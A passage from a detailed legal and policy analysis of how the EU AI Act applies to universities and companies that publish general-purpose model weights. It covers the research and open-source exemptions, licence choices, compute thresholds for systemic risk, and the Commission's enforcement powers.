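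One could also argue that product law covers only finished products, which come from industry and not from research. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act goes beyond ordinary product safety, and that nobody can say when an AI system is finished because it may adapt after deployment. The second point doesn't fit published weights, which stay the same until someone changes them. A better reply is that Article 3(63) describes general-purpose models as things that others can integrate into their own systems. The Act therefore regulates them as components, and a releaser can't avoid it by pointing out that nobody has built the product yet. The finished-product argument works best for real by-products of research, such as the intermediate versions of Apertus that its makers published so that others could study the training. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) draw a similar line in *Balancing Innovation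 and Regulation*, writing that institutions releasing a model "as a finished product" must comply.

Some people would welcome duties for researchers, and the history of Stable Diffusion gives them a reason. Wernick and Meding agree that certain models should not be freely available even for science, but they object that the Act was not designed to identify those models. Its research provisions depend on what a model is for and whether it has reached the market, and they apply equally to a harmless grammar model and one that could help an abuser.

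### Product work presented as research

Regulators have reason to fear that firms could exploit a wide exemption, even if universities have reason to fear a narrow one. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) look for ways firms could obey the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, which gives firms an incentive to avoid it. Article 2(6) does not clearly exclude commercial research, so a firm could structure product work as scientific research to qualify for the exemption.

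Yew and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A firm could claim the exemption and then publish nothing useful, or publish results that only a company with its hardware could apply. It could also attract scarce researchers with the promise of open-ended work, patent what they find, and begin complying only after its competitors have gone. Or it could call a project research while expecting the resulting data and models to leak into its products. They cite whaling as a precedent, since Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption. They acknowledge that little such behaviour has come to light under the AI Act so far, so this is a forecast.

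The Act already limits these tactics. Work that serves a product fails the "sole purpose" test, and any product must comply once it reaches the market, whatever the firm called the earlier stages. Apollo Research argues that the Act can also apply to a system a firm uses only internally, unless the firm built and uses it purely for science, but accepts that this remains an open question. The larger difficulty is proof, because outsiders cannot see why a company trained a model that it never released.

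Open-weight releases are less prone to this abuse because an upload is public and dated. Oddly, though, a university that shares a scientific model may lose its exemption the same day, while a company that keeps one secret can stay exempt for as long as it likes. Yew and colleagues cite the view that it would be unfair to let anyone use the exemption without making their results public, but Article 2(6) does not require publication.

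A simple exemption for anything a university publishes would create a loophole. Stability AI paid for the computers that trained Stable Diffusion, and a university researcher was one of the two people who led the work. Under that exemption, a company in Stability AI's position could ask its academic partner to upload the model. Any protection for academic publishing would have to take account of who funded the model and who expected to profit from it. Wernick and Meding agree that companies should not be able to use accommodations for academics to avoid a provider's duties.

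### Three releases

**Apertus.** Apertus would be hard to fit under Article 2(6) because research was only one of its purposes, even though the Swiss universities trained it in public institutions and released it with a long technical report. The licence allows commercial use, Swisscom contributed to the project and offers the model to business customers, and firms and public authorities were expected users from early on. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) covered the training and testing, but only until the makers placed the model on the EU market.

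The safer conclusion is that EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS became providers under the Act when they first made Apertus available in the EU. Their best argument against this would be that they did not supply it there commercially, since Swisscom's business is mainly in Switzerland and people in the EU can download the weights for free from a public institution. That argument probably fails on the Blue Guide's factors, because the team has issued a second version, businesses use the model as its makers hoped, and a company helped to produce it.

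Suppose the research unit of a large software company trains a language model to test a new method and uploads the weights when a conference accepts the paper. The company charges nothing and has no plans for a product. Before publication, the unit might qualify for the research exemption in Article 2(6). According to Wernick and Meding, commentators have accepted that work at units such as Google Health could count as scientific research in some circumstances.

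After the upload, the company would struggle to show that it acted outside a business context. Its business is supplying software, and a well-regarded free model brings it customers, recruits and outside developers. A research-only licence would make little difference, because the definition of a general-purpose model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The company should expect a provider's duties from the day of the upload. The word "research" on a model's page would not exempt it, but a narrower model, such as the speech generator VibeVoice, might be exempt because it can't do a wide enough range of tasks.

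A group at an EU university trains a general-purpose model to study how such models learn grammar. It has no company partner, publishes the weights once and moves on to other work. Two years later, a start-up the group has never heard of builds a tutoring app on the model.

The commercial-activity argument is strongest in this case. A single release by a public institution for a scientific study looks more like an occasional supply by a charity than like business, and recital 109 supports this view. If that is right, the university never placed the model on the market, and the start-up's later success does not change that. On Wernick and Meding's broader reading, the university became a provider on the day it published the model, two years before anyone made money from it.

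The narrow reading, however, leaves a gap. The start-up is the provider of its app but did not develop the model, so it is unclear who has to document the model. Bizzaro and Napolitano ask whether anyone would have to check a trained model's compliance all the way back to its origin, and call that practically impossible. It would at least be difficult here, since the people who chose the training data may have left the university. The Commission has an interest in avoiding such gaps, so it has a reason to prefer the broad reading.

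Small changes in the facts would also change the answer. The release would begin to look like the first step of a business if members of the group founded the start-up, or if the university sold support to the start-up or trained new versions at its request.

### The guidance that has not arrived

The Commission has known about the problem for at least a year. On 19 November 2025 it proposed amending the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. According to Wernick and Meding, the proposal recognised the need for guidelines on how Articles 2(6) and 2(8) apply in practice, though mainly because of medical AI research. Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations, also reports that stakeholders have asked for more detail on the research exemptions.

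The amendments became law in July 2026 but did not settle the matter. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to either article, to Article 3(63), or to the definitions of placing and making available on the market. The promised guidelines do not appear to have been published by early December 2026. The October version of the European Commission's *AI Act* page presents finished guidelines on prohibited practices and on what counts as an AI system. There is still no official statement of when an academic upload is commercial.

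Guidelines that deal mainly with medicine might not help much with language models. A hospital testing a diagnostic tool needs to know when a trial becomes real-world use, but a university with a general-purpose model needs to know whether its upload is commercial, and whether a company's money or computers make it commercial. Wernick and Meding also want the Commission to say whether a releaser can limit its duties by stating that a model is for research only. They doubt that such a statement would be enough for a general-purpose model, and under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a releaser that restricted its model in this way would lose the open-source exemption.

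A group that may one day publish a general-purpose model can protect itself with fairly little effort by keeping records of its training data from the start. Article 2(8) lifts the Act's duties while the work is under way, but the training-data summary that a provider must publish at release covers data collected during that period. Reconstructing those records two years later, after the doctoral students have left, would be much harder.

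## Choosing a licence and claiming the open-source exemption

The AI Act's open-source exemption lifts some duties from models and systems released under a free and open-source licence. The provider of a general-purpose model has two duties under any licence, one of which is to summarise the training data, but an open licence can remove most of the others. A releaser can plan for this exemption more easily than for the research exemption because the Commission has published detailed conditions for it. To qualify, however, a releaser has to let almost anyone use the model for almost anything, which makes it harder to argue that the model exists only for science.

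### Two exemptions that people confuse

Article 2(12) concerns AI systems, such as chatbots and spam filters. It exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, but the Act still applies to high-risk systems, to the practices that Article 5 prohibits, and to systems covered by the transparency rules in Article 50, which include those that interact with people or generate text, images, audio or video.

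Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide from Linux Foundation Europe, points out that these exceptions leave only systems of minimal or no risk exempt, and that the Act puts no obligations on those anyway. A university that offers its language model to the public through a chat window therefore gains nothing from Article 2(12). Since August 2026 it has had to tell visitors that they are dealing with a machine, whatever the licence.

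Articles 53(2) and 54(6) concern general-purpose AI models. They leave the model within the Act and lift three particular duties from its provider.

| Duty | Article | Under the open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, including training, testing and evaluation results | 53(1)(a) | Lifted |
| Information for developers who build the model into their own systems | 53(1)(b) | Lifted |
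| A representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | 54 | Lifted |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53(1)(c) | Remains |
| A public summary of the content used for training | 53(1)(d) | Remains |

The last two duties, on training data and copyright, still apply to exempt models because published weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer handled copyright. The copyright policy must cover opt-outs, which are notices by rights holders that they don't want their works used for text and data mining. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

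The exemption in Article 2(12) mentions only systems, and the Act distinguishes systems from models, so a releaser should not rely on it for a general-purpose model. Even specialists confuse it with the separate exemption for models. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, treats the limits in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) as exceptions to a general exemption in Article 2(12), which would mean that an open model starts out exempt from the whole Act. Kazeeva still correctly concludes that the relief for models affects only two of the Act's 113 articles.

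### What the relief is worth

Kazeeva argues that the exemption has little practical value, because a provider must publish much of the same information to qualify for it. That is true for a model as thoroughly documented as Apertus, but less true for one whose developer publishes the weights and keeps its methods secret. The technical documentation has to explain how the provider obtained and selected its data, how much computation it used and how much energy the model consumed, but the exemption's own conditions require none of this. The exemption therefore saves the most work for the releasers who disclose the least, even though it is meant to reward transparency.

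Kazeeva also thinks that the exemption benefits providers outside the EU most, because they do not have to appoint a representative, and calls this a major loophole. The complaint about unequal treatment seems overstated, since providers based in the EU never needed a representative. The practical worry is better founded, because without a representative the Commission has nobody inside the EU to ask for documents. This matters more with a distant company than with the Swiss universities behind Apertus, which also benefit from the exemption.

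### The Commission's conditions

The Act does not precisely define a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide the details.

A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence grants the rights to access, use, modify and distribute it. Anyone must be able to obtain the model without paying, and the releaser may not use its intellectual property rights to restrict what people do with it. The releaser may ask for credit. It may also require people who pass the model on to keep the same or comparable terms; otherwise, recipients can modify the model and sell the result under a closed licence.

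The releaser must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. At a minimum, the usage information must cover the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system. Weights published with only a one-line description would not qualify for the exemption, even under a permissive licence.

Finally, the releaser may not monetise the model. Charging for it is the obvious case, but the Commission interprets the word more widely.

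A model can meet these conditions without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, and vice versa. The Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published its AI definition in October 2024. Unlike the Commission, it requires developers to release the code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It also requires them to let people use the model for any purpose, whereas the Commission tolerates some safety restrictions. However, the Initiative allows developers to sell open-source products, while the Commission rules out most sales.

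### Borderline arrangements

A releaser may verify users as a reasonable security measure, as long as this does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A university could ask downloaders to confirm who they are, but it probably could not turn away everyone outside academia. For the same reason, Meta's case-by-case approval of applicants for the first LLaMA would disqualify the model from the exemption, even without its research-only licence.

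Collecting personal data is riskier. The European Commission treats requiring personal data for access like charging money, unless the data are used only for the model's security and bring no commercial gain. Apertus 1.5, for example, has a login. If its makers used the list of recipients only to warn them about a flaw, they should keep the exemption. If a commercial partner used the list to find customers, the model could lose it. On a strict reading, a research group that collected names to show its funders who uses the model would also put the exemption at risk, because that purpose isn't security. This seems harsher than the Commission intended, but a cautious group would count downloads without collecting names.

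Dual licensing, in which academics use a model for free and companies pay, counts as monetisation. It would suit a university that wants income from industry without charging colleagues, but the university would lose the open-source exemption.

Whether paid hosting counts as monetisation depends on whether people can get the model another way. If the provider's own paid platform is the only source, the model is monetised, and the same applies to a free platform that shows paid advertisements. If anyone can also download the weights freely, a paid service is an optional extra, so Swisscom's service for business customers does not endanger the exemption for Apertus. Providers can also sell support or a premium version, so long as the open model works without them. Transactions between microenterprises don't count as monetisation.

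The hardest case is a licence that forbids dangerous uses. Under the guidelines, a releaser may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A ban on using the model to develop weapons would probably meet these conditions, while a vague ban on anything harmful might not.

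However, an earlier paragraph of the same guidelines allows no restrictions on use except requirements to give credit and to distribute under the same terms. Recital 102 likewise describes a licence under which users can "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" the model. A court could decide that the Commission has interpreted the exemption more broadly than the Act allows, so a releaser with a safety licence has a weaker claim to it than one with a plain open licence.

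### Research-only or open

The guidelines list restrictions to non-commercial or research-only use among the terms that disqualify a licence from the open-source exemption. This creates a conflict for universities, because a research-only licence is evidence that they released the model for scientific purposes. If they choose an open licence to stay eligible for the exemption, they also allow commercial uses, which make a purely scientific purpose harder to claim.

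A research-only licence protects a university less than it appears to. The exemption for work done solely for science probably doesn't cover publishing a model, whatever the licence. The licence could still help the university argue that it did not supply the model in the course of a commercial activity. If that argument succeeds, the university has no provider's duties and needs no exemption. If it fails, the university must meet all of a provider's duties, whereas with an open licence it would need only the copyright policy and the training summary.

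A little algebra shows when the gamble makes sense. Let *F* be the work that the full duties require and *R* the work that remains under the open-source exemption. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities treat the upload as marketing when the licence is open, and *q* the chance when it is research-only. The expected work is *pR* with an open licence and *qF* with a research-only licence, so the research-only licence is better only if

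*q* / *p* < *R* / *F*.

If the two remaining duties make up half the work, for instance, the research-only licence has to cut the chance *p* by more than half. It is unlikely to do that for a software company, because the licence hardly changes the company's business context. It might for a university that publishes once and has no commercial partner, but *p* is already fairly low there. The calculation also leaves out penalties. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a group that wrongly assumed it had no duties would have prepared for none of them.

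Under the AI Act, an open licence is therefore the safer choice for most releasers of general-purpose models. A group with a small or narrow model can choose more freely, because a model outside the general-purpose category does not carry the duties that the exemption removes. The Commission raised its computation threshold above the draft figure partly because it decided that the smaller models among its original examples did not represent what the Act should cover. Academic groups and nonprofits had trained those models only for research.

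A developer outside the EU can also exclude distribution and use in the EU. If it does so clearly, the guidelines treat whoever later builds the model into a system for the EU market as the model's provider. This makes little sense for most research releases because it would shut out European colleagues, and a notice would probably not be enough if anyone in the EU could still download the file.

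Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) compare the main families of licence in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report. The table shows how the Commission's conditions apply to four types.

| Licence | Example | Open-source exemption | Help in claiming a scientific purpose | Control over use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Apertus | Available | None, since it allows commercial use | Almost none |
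| Research-only | The first LLaMA | Lost | Some | Broad on paper |
| User threshold | Llama 3.1, which very large platforms need separate permission to use | Lost | None | Over the largest companies |
| Safety restrictions | BLOOM, whose licence bans uses such as surveillance and disinformation | Possible, if the restrictions are proportionate | Little | Over the listed uses, on paper |

A user threshold is the worst licence term for a research group to choose. It disqualifies the model from the open-source exemption and does nothing to show a scientific purpose. It makes more sense for Meta, which competes with companies that have huge numbers of users, than for a university, which has no obvious reason to single them out.

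### Whether a releaser can enforce restrictions

The control in the last column may not exist in practice. Open-source software licences work around the world because copyright protects software. Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed 20 experts and surveyed 37, and one interviewee, a technical developer, argued that model weights may fall outside both copyright and the EU's special protection for databases. A licence would then be little more than a contract with whoever accepted it, and someone who got LLaMA through a torrent had not accepted one. If the interviewee is right, a university that chose a research-only licence could lose the exemption without gaining the control it wanted.

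Responsible AI licences such as BLOOM's are also largely untested in court. Another interviewee warned that they create a "false sense of security", because developers may assume that users are obeying the terms. An expert group convened by the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open technology for development work, recommended against accepting these licences, partly because it considered them too hard to enforce. Restrictions also burden honest users. Even a "don't break the law" clause obliges a careful developer to ask the rights holder which country's law applies.

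Stable Diffusion's licence did not prevent abuse, which supports these doubts. But Stinckwich and colleagues see some value in such licences as a statement of what the releaser expects, alongside other forms of oversight. The licences probably influence large companies most, since those have lawyers and a reputation to lose. A releaser who mainly fears anonymous offenders probably can't rely on a licence to stop them.

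### Openness in name only

The exemption gives companies a reason to call a model open while giving away as little as possible. Yew and colleagues discuss this as "open-washing". A company might withhold documentation, put the model behind a sign-up form or attach a restrictive licence. It might also leave out the safety classifiers or watermarking tools, or publish a model that is too expensive for most people to run. Large firms could also use free models to undercut competitors, which some critics call "AI dumping".

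Companies tried to widen the exemption. Kazeeva reports that in September 2023 Meta asked legislators to extend it to large general models, which the European Parliament's draft had left out, and to licences "similarly permissive" to open-source ones. The final Act partly exempted such models but did not adopt the looser licence wording. The Commission's guidelines later ruled out user thresholds like the one in the Llama 3.1 licence.

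Yew and colleagues wrote before those guidelines appeared, and some of the tactics they describe would now fail. A restrictive licence or missing usage information disqualifies a model, and a sign-up form has to meet the rules on verification and personal data. Other tactics would still work, because a provider need not release its training code or ensure that its model runs on affordable hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, need about 1.6 terabytes of memory. The first Stable Diffusion ran in less than 10 gigabytes. Far fewer people can run the larger model, even if everyone has the same right to use both.

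Defenders of the exemption argue that open publication benefits everyone. Kazeeva cites a study for the Commission that put open-source software's contribution to the European economy at €65 billion to €95 billion in 2018. This is weak evidence for AI models, because nobody can yet read and repair weights the way programmers read and repair software. The US cybersecurity agency CISA makes a more relevant argument, comparing open models with open security tools. Most specialists think these tools help defenders more than attackers, who can often get them anyway. Seger and colleagues, whom Kazeeva also cites, expect the balance to shift towards attackers as models become more capable.

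The Act partly accommodates both views by withdrawing the exemption from models with systemic risk. For ordinary research models, the best defence of the exemption is that it is modest: it removes paperwork requirements that a small group might struggle to meet, and it does not legalise any prohibited use. It mainly disadvantages people who build products. The company whose app gave a patient the wrong dose in the earlier example would have received a description of the model's capabilities and limitations, but would have had no right under the Act to the fuller information that other providers must supply.

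### What releasers write about the Act

In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, published in November, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) looked for signs that people who share models on Hugging Face are responding to the Act. They gathered data on the site's public models, datasets and apps created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained its power to impose fines. They searched for the Act's name, abbreviation and number in about 4.2 million description pages, a million discussions and more than 70 million notes on file changes.

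The search produced 3,332 matches. Two people labelled each one independently, agreed on 96% and settled the rest together. They discarded more than half as irrelevant or not in English, often because "aia" is also the code for the Arosi language. This left 1,394 description pages, 41 discussions and 132 notes on changes.

The description pages included 1,012 for models, about one in every 2,000 model pages. Of these, 955 contained a statement about compliance or who was responsible for it. The statements were typically no longer than a paragraph, and some owners passed the responsibility to users. Only nine model or dataset pages claimed that the Act did not apply. One owner relied on a threshold of 10^23 operations and attributed it to the Act, although it comes from the Commission's guidelines.

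Someone alleged a violation in 15 of the 41 discussions, but one user started ten of these, and others reported that user as spam in three of them. The discussions also contain some evidence that the Act has affected releases. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had retired those models partly to prepare for the Act's requirements.

These counts are weak evidence of compliance. A provider can keep its documentation elsewhere, and many models on the site are probably too small or too narrow to count as general-purpose. A page that claims compliance may also be wrong. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that some publishers stay silent because they are relying on the open-source exemption, but this is a guess, since they did not ask the publishers.

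They also doubt that all such publishers would qualify, and there is better evidence for that. In an earlier study they cite, only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form. Some of the others may have stated their terms elsewhere on the page, but anyone who publishes weights with no licence at all has not granted the four rights that the exemption requires. A correctly licensed general-purpose model also needs a copyright policy and a training summary, which the study did not check for.

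## Checking for systemic risk before release and after wide adoption

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, must meet all the ordinary duties and four extra ones, even if the model has an open licence. A research group can usually tell before training whether its model will fall into this category, because the main test is the number of operations used in training. The European Commission can also designate a model after release, partly because many people have adopted it, and this is much harder to predict.

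### Two routes to systemic-risk status

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 operations in total. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission declines to specify the required level of capability, which it expects to rise as models improve.

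The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. Either way, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, such as the model's size and how many people use it.

A very capable model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations may meet the Article 51 definition of a model with systemic risk, yet its provider does not have to notify the Commission. Under the guidelines, a provider has to notify only when its model crosses the 10^25 threshold or when it makes a large modification to a model that already has systemic risk, and both triggers depend on computation. The Act allows the Commission to add a further test, but unless it does, it has to find such models itself.

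### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computers for large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run starts. A consortium with a large enough allocation on a public supercomputer might have to notify the Commission months before it has a model to test. It would also have to decide who sends the notice. According to the guidelines, the provider of a jointly developed model is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself.

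The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A group whose estimate is above about 7.7 × 10^24 therefore can't be sure of staying below the 10^25 threshold, because the actual total could be 30% higher.

Early notification fits poorly with Article 3(63), under which a model still in research or development is not yet a general-purpose AI model. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, calls this a structural gap, because a dangerous model that its developer never plans to release might escape the duties. The Commission evidently thinks a provider that plans to release its model must notify anyway. Article 52 supports this view because it covers models that will meet the threshold, but a laboratory with no plans to publish can reasonably argue that it does not have to notify.

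A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, which can include benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of them. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time and considers how far its training compute exceeded the threshold. A public research model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations and two years behind the most advanced ones would have a good case. However, the full duties apply while the Commission decides, and even if it accepts the argument, it can later designate the model as posing systemic risk.

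At this stage, the Commission will not exempt a model on the basis of safeguards its provider has added or plans to add, since the risks remain and need continuous attention. This rule is hard to fault for open weights, because anyone with the file can try to train the safeguards away, though providers might object that it gives them no credit for good work. A developer that kept dangerous material out of the training data could argue instead that the model lacks the relevant capabilities, but that argument might still fail if the model has strong general abilities.

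### The arithmetic for open models

The rule of thumb used earlier for Apertus, six operations per parameter per token, shows how close a model comes to the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, uses a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only some of its parameters. The table counts only those active parameters and uses the commonly cited figures for the model.

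| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, smaller | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% |
| Apertus, larger | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |

The Apertus team counted 6.74 × 10^24 floating-point operations for training the larger model, about two-thirds of the 10^25 threshold. If the true figure were 30% higher, it would be 8.8 × 10^24, still below the threshold.

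Later versions could change the answer. The Commission treats any further work a provider does on a model after the main training run, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the computation accumulates. If the Swiss team trained Apertus 1.5 further from the original weights, it has to add that computation to the original total. It had room for about 3.3 × 10^24 more operations before reaching the threshold, or about 7.8 trillion tokens at 70 billion parameters.

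It is harder to tell whether Meta's Muse Spark Open crossed the line. With 42 billion active parameters, it would reach the line after about 40 trillion tokens of training. The Commission's guidelines describe two small models trained on 36 trillion tokens each, so Meta could plausibly have crossed the line. Using all 816 billion parameters in the formula would lower the number of tokens needed to reach it to 2 trillion. The Commission's version of the formula does refer to total parameters, but it is meant for dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token.

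A firm answer requires Meta's own count. Besides the main training run, providers must count fine-tuning and the generation of any synthetic training data they keep private, including data they discard. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the generation of all 100 counts. Generating publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, so a research group that publishes its data gets a slightly lower total than a company that keeps the same data private. Providers can also leave out safety testing and failed experiments.

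### What a compute line misses

Judged by training computation alone, Apertus looks like a greater risk than DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, even though Apertus is weaker. Training the larger Apertus model took about twice as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built. Unless the extra training for R1 tripled the total, R1 stayed below the threshold. Yet Özcan and colleagues describe an updated R1 as close to the best closed models of 2025, while the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at its release.

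Efficiency gains make such mismatches more common. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations today would take 10^25 in two years and 5 × 10^24 in three, when nobody would have to report it.

How much this matters depends on the kind of danger. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a model with the same abilities might no longer qualify in three years anyway. But a model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers does not become harmless just because better models exist. Defences may improve in the meantime, but the Act's definition does not require anyone to check.

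Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates another gap. The provider of the new model has to count the computation used to generate private training data but can leave out the computation used to train the stronger model. A laboratory could spend 5 × 10^25 operations on a large model and 2 × 10^24 on a distilled one, then release only the distilled model, which would be well below the threshold.

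The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI, attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The report argues for American alternatives, so the committee has a reason to play down Chinese engineering. If the report is even partly right, though, the amount of computation used to train a Chinese open model may be a poor guide to what the model can do.

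The best argument for the compute threshold is that providers can calculate a model's training compute before training, whereas they can't test its capabilities until there is a model to test. The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" and can adjust the threshold or add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by the Act. Lowering the threshold would cover more efficient models but also more public research models like Apertus. Adding a capability benchmark would be better, provided a small group could afford to run it.

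### When wide use can lead to designation

Designation lets the Commission act on models that fall below the compute threshold. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training computation, and the kinds of input and output among the criteria. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. It must presume such an impact once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

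Passing that figure does not automatically give a model systemic risk, because the presumption settles only one criterion and recital 111, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for an "overall assessment" of all of them. The text is less clear about whether reach alone could be enough. Recital 111 also says that a model should count if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which suggests that it could. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which a popular but mediocre model doesn't have.

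Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, argue that a model's reach matters when judging systemic risk. They worry mainly about bias. A chatbot that leans slightly towards one side of a political question has little effect on one person, but across millions of people it could shift public opinion, even if the model is not especially capable. They think such harms are less severe than the catastrophes people fear from frontier models, but almost certainly happening already. They concede that a test based on reach alone would burden more providers and could distract from the most dangerous models.

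Any such test is hard to apply to downloaded weights. Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and they reject download counts as too disconnected from use. A regulator would need to know how many people in the EU used a particular model in a given month, and whether that number later fell. Apertus has four million downloads and about 70 known deployments, but a regulator could not tell from either figure whether 10,000 European businesses use it.

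The legal wording refers to users to whom a model "has been made available", whether or not they use it. On a literal reading, any model on Hugging Face is available to every European business with an account there. That would make the presumption almost meaningless, so a narrower reading is more likely, perhaps one limited to businesses that registered for the model itself. The login for Apertus 1.5 could then produce the list that the Commission would count.

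Röttger and colleagues propose that whoever offers a model through a website or a programming interface should report its monthly users, and that the authorities should add up the reports for each model. For Apertus, this would mean asking Swisscom and Public AI as well as the universities. Companies that run a model for their own staff would also report if they had enough users. Individuals running it at home would not, because the researchers expect them to add little to the total when the threshold is likely to be in the millions. These reports would measure use much better than download counts do, but a releaser could not compile them itself, and Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows anyone to demand them. The American committee found that businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models but that much of this use is hard to track.

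A designated provider has the extra duties from the day the Commission informs it of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. For a university, the decision could come after the people who trained the model have left, and it would end the relief the open-source exemption had given. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A group planning to build on someone else's weights should check that list first.

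### Four extra duties, and when they still work

*Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, sets out the four duties. They apply before and after release, but publishing the weights changes what a provider can achieve with each.

| Duty | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it in tests | The provider can delay or cancel the release if the results are bad | The results can inform warnings and later versions |
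| Assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU | The provider can filter data, add safeguards or keep the weights private | The provider can publish advice and fix its own hosted service, but not other people's copies |
| Record and report serious incidents and possible remedies | The duty covers theft of the weights and accidents in development | The provider depends largely on what others tell it |
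| Protect the model and its computers against cyberattack | Good security prevents theft | Only unpublished versions and the provider's own computers still need protection |

Once a provider releases a model's weights, it can no longer keep them from people who would misuse them, or act on a test result while nobody else has the model. It can still evaluate the model, and the Commission expects it to keep assessing risk for the model's whole life, but it can't remove the danger it measures. A group that expects its model to cross the systemic-risk threshold should therefore finish its most serious testing before it announces a release date, when a bad result is still easy to act on.

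### The Code of Practice and "similarly safe" models

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code and may reduce fines for those that do. Providers that don't sign must explain how else they comply and may receive more requests for information.

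The European Commission lists Mistral AI, the French developer known for open-weight models, among the signatories, along with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list, so most of the companies behind the strongest open-weight models would have to demonstrate compliance another way.

Özcan and colleagues report that, because misuse of open weights is hard to monitor after release, the Code encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. This is sensible, but warnings work only on people who want to avoid harm, and fine-tuning may remove the safeguards.

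Other parts of the Code are more demanding. Signatories have two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and must keep detailed safety records for at least ten years. A company can assign staff to this work, but a university laboratory whose funding runs for three or four years would need its institution to take it over.

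According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, the Code's signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one already found to comply. They show similarity through comparable benchmark results and other characteristics, such as architecture. The similarity exception could save a research group considerable money when it releases a second version of its own model.

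A group's comparison of its open model with another company's closed one would be less convincing, because outsiders usually lack the necessary information about the closed model. Even with that information, the comparison would leave out the filters and account bans that help keep a closed model safe, whereas people who download an open model can run it without such safeguards. An earlier open-weight model is a better reference, since anyone can examine its weights and people have already had time to attack it.

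### What a recall order could achieve

*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make binding any promises the provider offers there. In product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also tries to get back what people already have. With a closed model, a provider can do both by switching off access.

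A provider of open weights could at most delete its own download page, shut down any service it runs and stop releasing new versions. Article 93 addresses providers, so it doesn't by itself oblige a site like Hugging Face to remove copies that other people have uploaded. Copies would probably stay online, as they did on two large sites after Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5.

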